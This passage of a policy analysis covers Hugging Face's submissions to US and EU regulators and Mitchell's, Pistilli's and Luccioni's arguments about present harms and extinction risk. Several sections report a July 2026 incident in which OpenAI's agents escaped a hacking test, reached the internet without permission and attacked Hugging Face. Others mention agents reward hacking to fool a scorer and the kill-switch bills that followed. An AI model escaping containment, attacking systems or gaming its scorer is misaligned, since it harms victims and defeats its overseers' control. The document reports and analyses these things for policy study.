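Delangue testified to the House science committee on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he said developers should document their models and datasets in detail. He asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers outside the largest companies access to computers and data. He wanted more people to help broaden AI's uses, instead of letting a few organisations improve "the depth of more capable models".

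His best example of openness helping safety was a method for watermarking machine-written text, which researchers at the University of Maryland had developed on OPT, Meta's open model. He also cited a Stanford study that compared AI developers' practices with the requirements of the European Union's draft AI law. BigScience was the only developer to score above 75 per cent, while Anthropic and several others scored below 25. The comparison favours open projects because many of the requirements concerned disclosure.

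Ten days earlier, the company had answered the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI developers accountable. *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, which summarises that answer, recommends that developers meet internal requirements such as documentation, that outsiders have enough access to check their claims, and that journalists and advocacy groups take part as well as engineers. It also calls for scrutiny at every stage of development, because checks at deployment alone encourage "surface-level compliance". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this last recommendation, since most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, which a rule for released products would not have covered.

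A photograph in The Information shows that Delangue also attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting on 13 September 2023. Mitchell submitted a statement to a later forum in November. She advised senators to start with the people AI affects rather than the technology, and divided those people into five groups: people who create data or appear in it, developers, organisations that deploy AI, users, and people on whom AI is used, whether or not they chose it.

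### Mitchell's chart for foreseeing harm

On 26 July 2023 Mitchell spoke to a group of House Democrats, alongside her former teacher Emily Bender. In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell (2023) called the solutions for safe AI "rather dry and boring". She said developers should decide on their goals before they start, select and measure their training data, test for foreseeable uses, and document all of it. She told the group that foresight is a skill, although some companies claim that nobody can predict a system's harms well. In her view, people who have suffered discrimination are often the best at recognising when a technology may cause more of it.

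Mitchell had earlier made a chart to help developers practise this skill. She includes it in her *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee* (2024) and recommends it to developers and auditors of high-impact AI. The chart has two rows, for intended and unintended uses. Its four columns are for users the developer had in mind, other users, affected people the developer had in mind, and other affected people. The developer fills in all eight cells. A further row lists uses that are out of scope because the system will not work for them.

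In an article for TIME, Mitchell applied the chart to Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in February 2024. She thought Google had foreseen that the model might show mostly white people and had probably added a component to correct this. But Google had not planned for users who want an accurate historical scene, which is an ordinary and legitimate use. She inferred this from the pictures, without knowledge of Google's code.

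The chart below is for an invented product, a program that copies the voice of someone who is losing the ability to speak.

| | Expected users | Unexpected users | Expected affected people | Unexpected affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use: speaking in one's own voice | A patient with motor neurone disease | A patient whose accent is missing from the training data | Relatives who talk with the patient | A flatmate whose voice is in the background of the recordings |
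| Unintended use: speaking as someone else | A carer who phones the patient's bank in her voice | A fraudster with a clip from social media | The patient, who loses her savings | A grandmother who hears her "grandson" ask for bail money |

Singing might be out of scope, and the developer should tell users so. The other entries suggest tests or safeguards. The developer can measure errors for each accent, and can make the program copy a voice only after the speaker has read a random sentence aloud. That would stop a fraudster who has only an old clip, but the carer could ask the patient to read the sentence, so the developer needs a different safeguard for that cell.

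Mitchell's chart does not cover how likely or how serious each outcome is, so a regulator cannot use it alone to decide what to deal with first. It is also limited to the outcomes that the person filling it in can imagine. But it can include an accident like the one in July 2026, in which OpenAI's testers were expected users, the open internet was an unintended setting, and Hugging Face was an unexpected victim. OpenAI had seen its agents get online weeks before that accident, so a lack of foresight was not the main problem.

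### Open weights and thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on the risks and benefits of open weights, and the NTIA asked the public for comments. In its March 2024 response, Hugging Face made arguments about marginal risk and objected to the order's use of a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation to identify dangerous models.

The company argued that no single number gives a reliable picture of what a model can do, and that developers will adapt to whatever threshold a government sets. It added that the models it found most concerning, such as those used to clone voices without consent, fall far below such thresholds. It proposed that developers start by voluntarily reporting which repeatable tests they had run. Later requirements would depend on how people use a model. All commercial products would have to meet transparency rules,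 and models that run on large amounts of cloud computing would get extra scrutiny, including security audits.

The extra scrutiny would fall mainly on companies that serve closed models to millions of people, so the proposal suits Hugging Face's business. It still makes sense, because a fault in a popular service reaches more people than one in a model few have downloaded. It would protect less well against rare but extreme dangers, because a single user with a very capable open model might cause great damage without much cloud computing.

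The company also told the NTIA that it was "mandating documentation for artifacts over 10,000 downloads", but its guide for developers says that model cards are not required. The company may have dropped the rule, or may enforce it without mentioning it in the guide, but anyone who relied on the comment would expect stricter documentation rules on the Hub than the guide describes.

### From Biden to Trump

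In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the White House then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Hugging Face replied on 14 March with a comment signed by Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman (*AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI*, 2025). VentureBeat contrasted the comment with the many calls at the time for minimal regulation.

Hugging Face (2025) asked for much of what Delangue had requested in 2023, including NAIRR, a stronger NIST and better documentation. It also asked the government to reserve part of its publicly funded computing for open-source projects and to give tax incentives to organisations that contribute to public data collections. Publishers were selling data to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, more than small open developers could pay.

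Hugging Face's reasons changed more than its requests between the 2024 and 2025 comments. The words "bias" and "discrimination", prominent in the 2024 comment, do not appear in the 2025 one. The 2025 comment treats energy use as a matter of scarcity and cost and does not mention carbon emissions. It recommends federal standards for measuring AI's efficiency, such as an "Energy Star rating for models", which is close to what Luccioni had just launched. But the aim here is to gain a "strategic advantage" for the United States.

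The company may have chosen these arguments to suit the new administration, since its signatories had long worked on AI's social effects. But it had used patriotic language before. VentureBeat reported that Delangue told the House committee in 2023 that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". The company called itself "based in the U.S." in 2023, "based in the U.S. and France" in 2024 and a "U.S. company" in 2025, so the 2025 description was partly a return to the 2023 one.

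Two claims in the 2025 comment need caution. The first is that $4 billion invested in open systems "could potentially generate $8 trillion in value". These figures come from an estimate of the value of existing open-source software. Rewriting that software once would cost about $4 billion, while companies would spend roughly $8 trillion if each had to write its own. This indicates that sharing software saves a great deal of work, but it does not predict the return on the next $4 billion, especially for AI models.

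Second, the comment says that open models had caught up with closed ones. Its example is OlympicCoder, a small Hugging Face model that it says beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7. One passage says the model won in mathematics, and another says it won in coding. A specialised model can beat a general one on competition problems without matching it on other tasks. The comment also presents parity only as good news, although parity would give open models the dangerous abilities of closed ones.

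### Extinction in the submissions

None of these texts denies that AI could cause human extinction, and only one of them brings the subject up.

| Text | Treatment of extinction or catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face on accountability, June 2023 | Absent from its summary |
| Delangue to the House, June 2023 | Left out; he mentions misuse by "malicious actors" |
| Mitchell to House Democrats, July 2023 | Left out; her examples include systems that persuade people to commit violence |
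| Hugging Face on open weights, March 2024 | Left out; fake sexual images are the most pressing risk |
| Mitchell to the Senate, September 2024 | Raised, and traced to training data |
| Hugging Face on the Action Plan, March 2025 | Left out; danger is mostly a matter of cybersecurity and reliability |

Hugging Face's comments cover misuse in detail but include very little about extinction or why the company's best-known researchers doubt that danger. Leaving extinction out is different from treating it as a form of misuse. The malicious actors Delangue describes are people who use a system as they please, whereas warnings of extinction often concern systems that act against everyone's wishes.

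Mitchell told the senators that people were divided over whether present harms or existential risk should come first, but said "the solutions are largely the same". She argued that a model trained on pictures of children can probably generate them, and that a model is likewise most likely to activate weapons while lying about it if similar behaviour appears in its training data. She said researchers should therefore vary the data under controlled conditions, record how behaviour changes, and repeat the tests as models grow. They could then predict what a model will do and choose its data accordingly.

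She had a personal reason to care about data. In 2015 she gave her own system photographs of an explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people, and the system described the explosion as great because most of the pictures it was trained on had cheerful captions.

The later experiments with filtered biology data support part of Mitchell's case. Reward hacking is harder to prevent by filtering training data, because a model can find a forbidden shortcut by trial and error without having read about it. Deleting stories about cheating from the training data of OpenAI's agents might not have removed their incentive to fool the scorer. Mitchell's experiments would help more with dangerous knowledge than with behaviour that the reward encourages. Where solutions to extinction risk and present harms do overlap, her claim weakens the argument that talk of extinction distracts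 from those harms.

She asked for protection for whistleblowers, audits under confidentiality agreements, and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. She also suggested that laws specify what companies must show, such as equal performance across protected groups, rather than how they must achieve it.

### What governments did

The NTIA's July 2024 report on open weights advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to collect and assess evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was close to what Hugging Face wanted. However, the agency had received 332 comments (NTIA, 2024), and many people made similar arguments, so its agreement with Hugging Face is not evidence that the company influenced it.

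California came closer to restricting large models when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on essential services causing at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut down their models, except for copies outside their control. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it regulated models based on their size rather than how people use them. Hugging Face had criticized the federal threshold for the same reason, but its list of policy papers includes nothing on SB 1047, so there is no basis for crediting it with the veto.

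In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Mitchell had asked the Senate for similar but broader protection, covering workers who disclose any harmful practice.

The senators who ran the Insight Forums heard more than 150 experts, according to the Senate AI Working Group. In May 2024 they recommended funding for NAIRR and NIST, which Delangue had also supported. The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, met some of the company's requests more fully than others.

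| Hugging Face's request, March 2025 | The Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make open models central to American leadership | Encourages them, and leaves the choice to publish to the developer |
| Fully implement and expand NAIRR | Supports moving it from a pilot to lasting operation |
| Develop open, high-quality datasets | Calls for better scientific datasets |
| Expand NIST's role in bringing experts together | Gives NIST more work on evaluation, but tells it to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk guidance |
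| Set federal standards for reporting AI's efficiency | Concentrates on supplying more electricity |

Hugging Face had the most success with proposals that matched the administration's aim of competing with China, and the least with those on energy, the subject its researchers had done most to measure. The Action Plan also called for tests of whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the White House took catastrophic misuse more seriously than Hugging Face had in its comment.

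### The "kill switch" bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They cited the attack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Lieu was a member of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology when Delangue testified before it in 2023, according to the hearing record.

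The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

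That exemption might cover the incident the sponsors cited, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test. A switch would also have made little difference in July. OpenAI could stop its models, but for about 12 days after they got online it did not know what they were doing.

Delangue declined to endorse the bill when CBS News asked him about it on 2 August. He said that preventing companies from releasing models was no solution, because the models in this case were unreleased. That is true, but the bill is about stopping a system rather than blocking its release. He asked instead for wider access to open models and a legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by agents. He also said the companies that create agents must be accountable for them.

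The disclosure duty is the better of his proposals. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and a public report then would have given other companies about six weeks' warning. The duty would provide that warning only if it covered escapes from test systems as well as completed attacks. It is stricter than the voluntary reporting his company recommended as a first step in 2024.

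The effect of a shutdown-switch requirement on Hugging Face depends largely on whether it covers copies of a model on other people's machines. Developers cannot shut those copies down, so a requirement that covered them would in effect make it illegal to publish the weights of any model above the cost threshold. If the requirement covered only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's did, open release could continue, but the government could not use the switch on the models that are hardest to recall.

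In the same interview, Delangue mentioned a recent letter in which Huang and other technology executives urged the Trump administration to give open models more support, and he presented it as agreement with his own view. Nvidia announced a month later that it was buying Delangue's company, so his and Huang's views were hardly independent.

Delangue's objection to blocking releases applies better to a draft bill that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could remove California's reporting rules.

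Congress had not passed the Kill Switch Act by 26 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote before the session ended. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

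## The Paris AI Action Summit and European law

Energy measurement won official support in France, though it was the subject on which Hugging Face had the least success in Washington. The French government hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following international meetings at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and in Seoul (May 2024). Hugging Face joined five projects presented in Paris and helped lead two of them, both about energy.

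### Hugging Face's part in the summit

| Project | Hugging Face's role | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score, which rates models by energy use | Co-creator | Salesforce, Cohere, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Frugal AI Challenge, a contest for low-energy models | Co-organiser | Data for Good, the French ecology ministry |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | One of many founding members | France and two United Nations agencies |
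| Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest | "Supporter" | The French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropies |
| ROOST, which develops free online safety tools | Partner | Google, OpenAI, Roblox, Discord |

Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), published on the summit's second day, presented ratings for 166 models. The project had already won two competitions for a place at the summit, neither of which committed anyone to using the ratings. The French government's press release *AI Action Summit* (2024) lists AI Energy Score and the Frugal AI Challenge among 35 projects that officials selected. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes AI Energy Score among 50 projects chosen from 770 applications.

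Entrants in the Frugal AI Challenge built models to detect climate misinformation in text, forest fires in pictures or illegal deforestation in sound recordings, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Frugal AI challenge*. More than 60 teams took part.

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) names Hugging Face among the founders of the sustainable-AI coalition, which had 91 partners. Nvidia, IBM and Baidu also joined, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, which account for much of the industry's electricity demand, are not on the list. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch accused the coalition of only pretending to be resolute about the climate.

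Hugging Face had a smaller part in Current AI, which began with $400 million. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) calls the company a supporter and Delangue a "champion", but does not say what either contributed. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) infers that supporters had promised less money than the core partners. Kahn's *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (2025) describes the letter that Delangue and nine others signed beforehand to request public datasets and incentives to develop small, open models that use less energy, a request that suited both Delangue's business and Luccioni's research.

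ROOST's founders raised more than $27 million for tools that find and report child sexual abuse material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Jernite wrote in *ROOST* that Hugging Face joined because companies often guard their safety tools as a competitive advantage and small developers can't afford to build their own. But free tools help only developers who choose to install them, and in July 2026 very few image tools on the Hub had any moderation.

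Luccioni was scheduled for a panel on sustainable AI with the chief executive of the oil company TotalEnergies, according to Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit*. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) listed Delangue as an expected participant. Pistilli was a speaker at a preparatory event at the Sorbonne on 4 February, according to SCAI's *ELEVATE, on the road to the Summit for Action on AI* (2025).

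### How the Paris declaration differed from the earlier ones

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 29 | 11 | About 60 |
| Extreme risks | Warns of possible "catastrophic" harm | A separate ministers' statement mentions systems that evade human oversight | Names no catastrophic harm, but commends the earlier summits' work on safety |
| Open models | No commitment | No commitment | A focus of the proposed "solutions" |
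| Environment | AI may help with climate and clean energy | The ministers welcome energy-efficient models and chips | Sustainable AI is a priority |

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls it the most inclusive of the three declarations but finds few concrete actions in it and no substantial commitments on the environment. The declaration's support for open models is also qualified. In the line reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), countries would support them "in compliance with countries frameworks". Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* still welcomed a major change from Bletchley, where participants had treated open-source AI as a risk. Mozilla makes open-source software and had campaigned for the change.

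Bengio, who had led an international scientific report on AI safety for the summit, complained that governments had missed a chance to take the risks of the most advanced models seriously. Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Japeto's *Paris AI Action Summit*. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Stanford researchers objected that leaders had put off making AI safe, which they compared to waiting for a catastrophic flood before building defences.

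The French government answered that the earlier summits had been too narrow. Kahn reports that it wanted to discuss job losses, discrimination and AI's benefits alongside existential risk. Its list of 35 projects offers some support for this, since it includes tests by Apollo Research of whether advanced models can deceive people. A report on the summit published by AI for Good, a United Nations programme, defends the summit's approach as pragmatic because it "looked to tools not rules". But tests are only tools, and unless a government decides what should happen when a model fails one, the developer can release it anyway.

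France also had an industrial motive. Its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, said the summit would "before anything else" show France's leadership and attractiveness in AI, Sifted reported. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* counts Hugging Face among the country's champions, though the company is based in New York.

The summit offers a rough test of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its organisers gave extreme risks much less attention than the Bletchley summit had. If those risks had been crowding out other work, governments should then have done more about discrimination, labour and pollution, but they mostly made voluntary promises. Soon afterwards the European Commission dropped a proposed liability law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, Wachter called this a worrying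 sign. A single summit can't settle the question, especially one held while countries were competing for investment, but it does suggest that industrial ambition can draw attention away from present harms at least as easily as fear of extinction can.

### The joint paper of 2023

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how people use it. It bans a few practices and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Commission's first version set no duties for a model unless somebody built it into a high-risk system. The European Parliament then added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

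In July 2023 Hugging Face responded jointly with GitHub, Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, and the think tank Open Future. Their paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, argues that Parliament had written the Act's duties with large companies in mind. A volunteer project has no staff to run a legal quality-management system, and may have no organisation that could keep records for ten years. EleutherAI operated for nearly three years without being a legal entity.

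The paper also says that volunteers cannot accurately log the energy they use, because only the owner of the computers can do so. This objection is weaker, because developers can estimate their energy use with CodeCarbon and lawmakers could have accepted estimates.

| Request in the paper | The final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | No formal definition, though the preamble gives examples |
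| Exempt people who develop open components together or share them in public repositories | Partly granted |
| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission created one |
| Allow limited tests in real-world conditions under the research exemption | Refused, though separate rules permit some tests |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models, and more for commercial ones or those above a threshold | Largely granted, with the extra duties based on a threshold |

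### What the Act exempts

The Act does not apply to open-source AI systems unless their use is high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so an employer who does it with an open-source model gets no exemption. Providers of open-source general-purpose models (earlier called "foundation models") are exempt from two of the four basic duties.

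| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

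For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The Act does not require developers to publish the training data itself, so many models that are only open-weight can count as open-source. A model whose licence forbids whole categories of use, as BLOOM's does, may not qualify.

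The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold that Hugging Face criticised in 2024. The Commission can add models trained with less computation, and developers can contest the presumption for their own models. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, or 4 per cent of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold, so Meta does not get an exemption for publishing its weights.

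The technical documentation must include the model's energy consumption, a figure that Luccioni wants every developer to publish. Lawmakers exempted open-source developers from the documentation requirement, so these developers do not have to record the figure.

### The code of practice and the data summary

The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, on how developers can meet them. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers respect websites' instructions to crawlers, take steps to stop models reproducing protected works, and provide a contact for complaints. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers write down in advance which risks they will test for and what level they consider acceptable, then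 evaluate the model and report to the AI Office.

The training-data summary is compulsory whether or not a developer signs the code. In the Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed or user data, and list the web domains from which they took the most text or images. A newspaper can learn from this that a developer copied its site, but an individual would need access to the data itself to look herself up, as Luccioni did in LAION-5B.

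Hugging Face commented on three successive drafts of the code. *EU AI Act* (2024), its post on the first draft, called the list of systemic risks at best narrow and at worst "a (partial) red herring", and said it followed the priorities of a few large developers. The company preferred to start with failures such as AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage, leaks of personal data, and hackers using AI to search huge amounts of material for weaknesses. It also wanted independent researchers to define and study the risks, with developers supplying the information.

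The third draft required assessment of four risks: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face accepted only cyberattacks as concrete enough to measure. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and dismissed the research behind it as mostly the work of companies that profit when their models seem powerful. This is much blunter than anything in its submissions to Washington.

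Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion did not create the large-scale danger to the public that the code's drafters feared, but "science fiction" is no longer a fair description of the hazard.

The company had a better argument about fairness. If scientists do not agree on how to test for a risk, a large firm can still produce an impressive report, while a small one that relies on shared methods has none to use. The drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to be affected. Hugging Face replied that small teams' models increasingly match the best ones. However, models that do so with little computation would normally stay below the threshold unless the Commission added them.

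Hugging Face also wanted energy figures and test results made public, after the third draft restricted them to regulators. It lost on most of these points. The final code kept all four risks and does not require developers who sign it to publish their energy use.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the new dates.

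| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those models' developers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Most duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | Since 2 August 2026 |
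| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and asylum | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Fines on developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that it have at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

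The amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They matter to Hugging Face because in July several leading image tools on the Hub would undress women in pictures on request. The company usually hosts such tools rather than building them, and the bans' requirements for hosts are less clear.

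The Act might not have covered the July intrusion, because it excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model. A version of the other model was already on sale, so OpenAI may have had to report that model's part in the attack.

Developers of the most advanced models must therefore already assess the risk of losing control of them, while employers who use AI to reject applicants have another year before the main rules apply to them. Mitchell and Luccioni could fairly call that the wrong order. But extinction warnings did not cause the delay, which White & Case attributes to the need for more time to prepare, since many of the technical standards for high-risk systems are unfinished.

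### How much Hugging Face changed

France already wanted energy-efficient AI before the summit. In June 2024 it had published a voluntary standard for "frugal AI", written with more than 100 companies, researchers and public bodies. Its electricity is largely nuclear, so it also had a commercial reason to make low carbon emissions a selling point. Macron advertised this electricity at the summit with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The environment would probably have been on the agenda even without Hugging Face, but the company contributed a working benchmark with published results, which gave officials something specific to present.

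Its influence on the AI Act is harder to isolate. Parliament's draft already said that sharing open-source components in a public repository did not put them on the market. In an earlier letter, published by Open Future (2024), Hugging Face and seven other organisations called a previous version of the exemption "appropriately scoped". The coalition was therefore defending and extending an idea that lawmakers had already accepted. It also included GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, and it was not the only source of pressure on lawmakers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, while the French developer Mistral lobbied for lighter ones.

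The joint paper and the Act are most alike in their two-level system of duties. The coalition may have helped bring this about, but other participants in the negotiations also favoured heavier duties for the most powerful models. The similarity alone does not show whose argument persuaded the negotiators, though drafts and correspondence from the autumn of 2023 might.

The code of practice is more revealing, because Hugging Face opposed what many large developers and safety researchers wanted from it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, was also critical, complaining that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven threats to fundamental rights (CDT 2024). Yet large-scale discrimination, which the first draft listed as a systemic risk, was not on the compulsory list in the third. Hugging Face suspected that the drafters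 had chosen risks the big laboratories were already willing to discuss. The drafters may also have been convinced by the case for those risks, since Bengio was one of the experts who led the drafting.

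## The researchers in French-language debate

Hugging Face's researchers made nearly all their best-known statements about extinction in English. Thomas Wolf and Clément Delangue are French, but Wolf wrote his 2025 essay on the limits of AI in English, and Delangue has mostly argued his case to American media. Even Pistilli and Luccioni, who have contributed the most to French-language debate, have left a thin record there, and little of it concerns extinction.

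### Ethics as a continuing practice

Pistilli, who is Italian, came to AI through local democracy. In her 2019 master's thesis at the Sorbonne, she examined how AI might help citizens take part in politics. She then worked for a startup that made chatbots to answer people's questions about public services. The journalist Gastineau (2024) reports in *Giada Pistilli, vigie de l’IA* that one of Pistilli's teachers dismissed the ethics of AI in 2017 as "un non-sujet", a non-topic.

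In her doctoral thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pistilli argues that philosophers and engineers should work together on chatbots. She says developers should use an ethical framework to set a system's first objectives, then revise the framework as problems appear. She also wants them to prefer narrow AI, built for a particular task, to AGI, because people can oversee and control narrow AI more easily. She wrote the thesis in English, but at a French university.

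She explained the practical side in French on 24 April 2024, at a hearing on AI held by the city of Paris. According to the transcript, Ville de Paris' *L’IA et l’éthique* (2024), she said that people often treat an ethical charter as the end of a project when it is the beginning. She said an organisation should return to its charter after six months or a year to check whether it still holds, and that values it cannot apply have no value.

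Pistilli also told the hearing that the seriousness of an error depends on its setting. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours wastes someone's afternoon if the place is a swimming pool, but may keep them from voting if it is a polling station. She had tested a chatbot with a community of 60,000 people around Dax, in south-west France. Citizens and officials used the same words differently, and officials first had to do extra work to adapt the software. She warned against using automation to shift responsibility, as when an official tells a claimant that the machine refused the benefit.

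Her approach to open release follows from this. She called it "ouverture éthique" (ethical openness) and said that a company cannot leave everything open to everyone. For example, researchers need racist and homophobic text to train software that detects it, so Hugging Face might host such material but let its owner restrict access to it.

Like Mitchell, Pistilli is a value pluralist, a position she discussed in *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, an episode of the English-language podcast The Good Robot. She told the Paris hearing that she dislikes the word "bias" because everyone asks questions from some point of view. She also said she doubts anyone who promises to remove bias, since content that stops promoting one viewpoint will favour another.

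This is more convincing for a chatbot's opinions than for a smile detector. Engineers can check whether a man in a photograph was smiling and reduce the difference in error rates between groups. They cannot do the same for a question like how much the rich should pay in tax.

### Doubt about machine minds

In *What lies behind AGI*, Pistilli (2022) summarises an earlier paper that begins with a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions, and he uses the rules to pass back good answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough to grasp meaning. Pistilli, like the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, describes language models as calculations of probability.

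The usual argument about alignment requires only that a system pursue a goal effectively, so Searle's argument does not rule out the risk of extinction, though some people think it does. If someone passes Searle's man a question about how to break into a bank's network, and his rulebook is good enough, the answer will work even though he cannot read it. Searle's argument would be a strong reply if the danger depended on consciousness. The French essayist Koenig, in a column about the 2023 pause letter, wrote that its signers mainly feared an AI with a form of consciousness, which would let it free itself from its creators and destroy life on Earth.

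Despite her doubts about machine minds, Pistilli wrote in 2022 that developers would need to limit a system's capabilities in advance "to ensure that AGI does not become a danger to society". She made two arguments that safety researchers could accept: people cannot properly judge or control a system whose full abilities are unknown, and nobody can assess a technology morally if it has no clear purpose.

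She gave more space, however, to the poorly paid workers who label training data and to the dominance of English, which can spread American values through models used everywhere. As a remedy, she proposed building many small systems, each adapted to its setting, instead of one for the whole world. Luccioni's measurements add another reason to prefer specialised models, which often use much less energy. But a specialised model can still be dangerous. For example, one that can only find flaws in software could help someone shut down a hospital.

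Pistilli's idea of ethics as a practice is also not enough to address extinction risk. Revising a charter after a year works if people can correct the mistakes they discover, but nobody could do that after human extinction. Her approach therefore still needs some fixed limits from the start. She asked for such limits in 2022 but didn't specify which abilities they should cover.

Almost every group wants humanity to survive, so value pluralism is also a weak objection to extinction warnings. It is a better objection to letting a few laboratories or experts decide what survival requires, for instance which countries may build powerful models.

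### Luccioni's case in Québec

Luccioni's *CV* lists two degrees from Paris, in linguistics and cognitive science, and a doctorate from UQAM, a French-speaking university in Montréal. Her arguments are quantitative. In 2023 she wrote a report for policymakers and regulators on the carbon footprint of AI models. Sandusky (2023) presented it in French for CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and noted that it used BLOOM as a case study.

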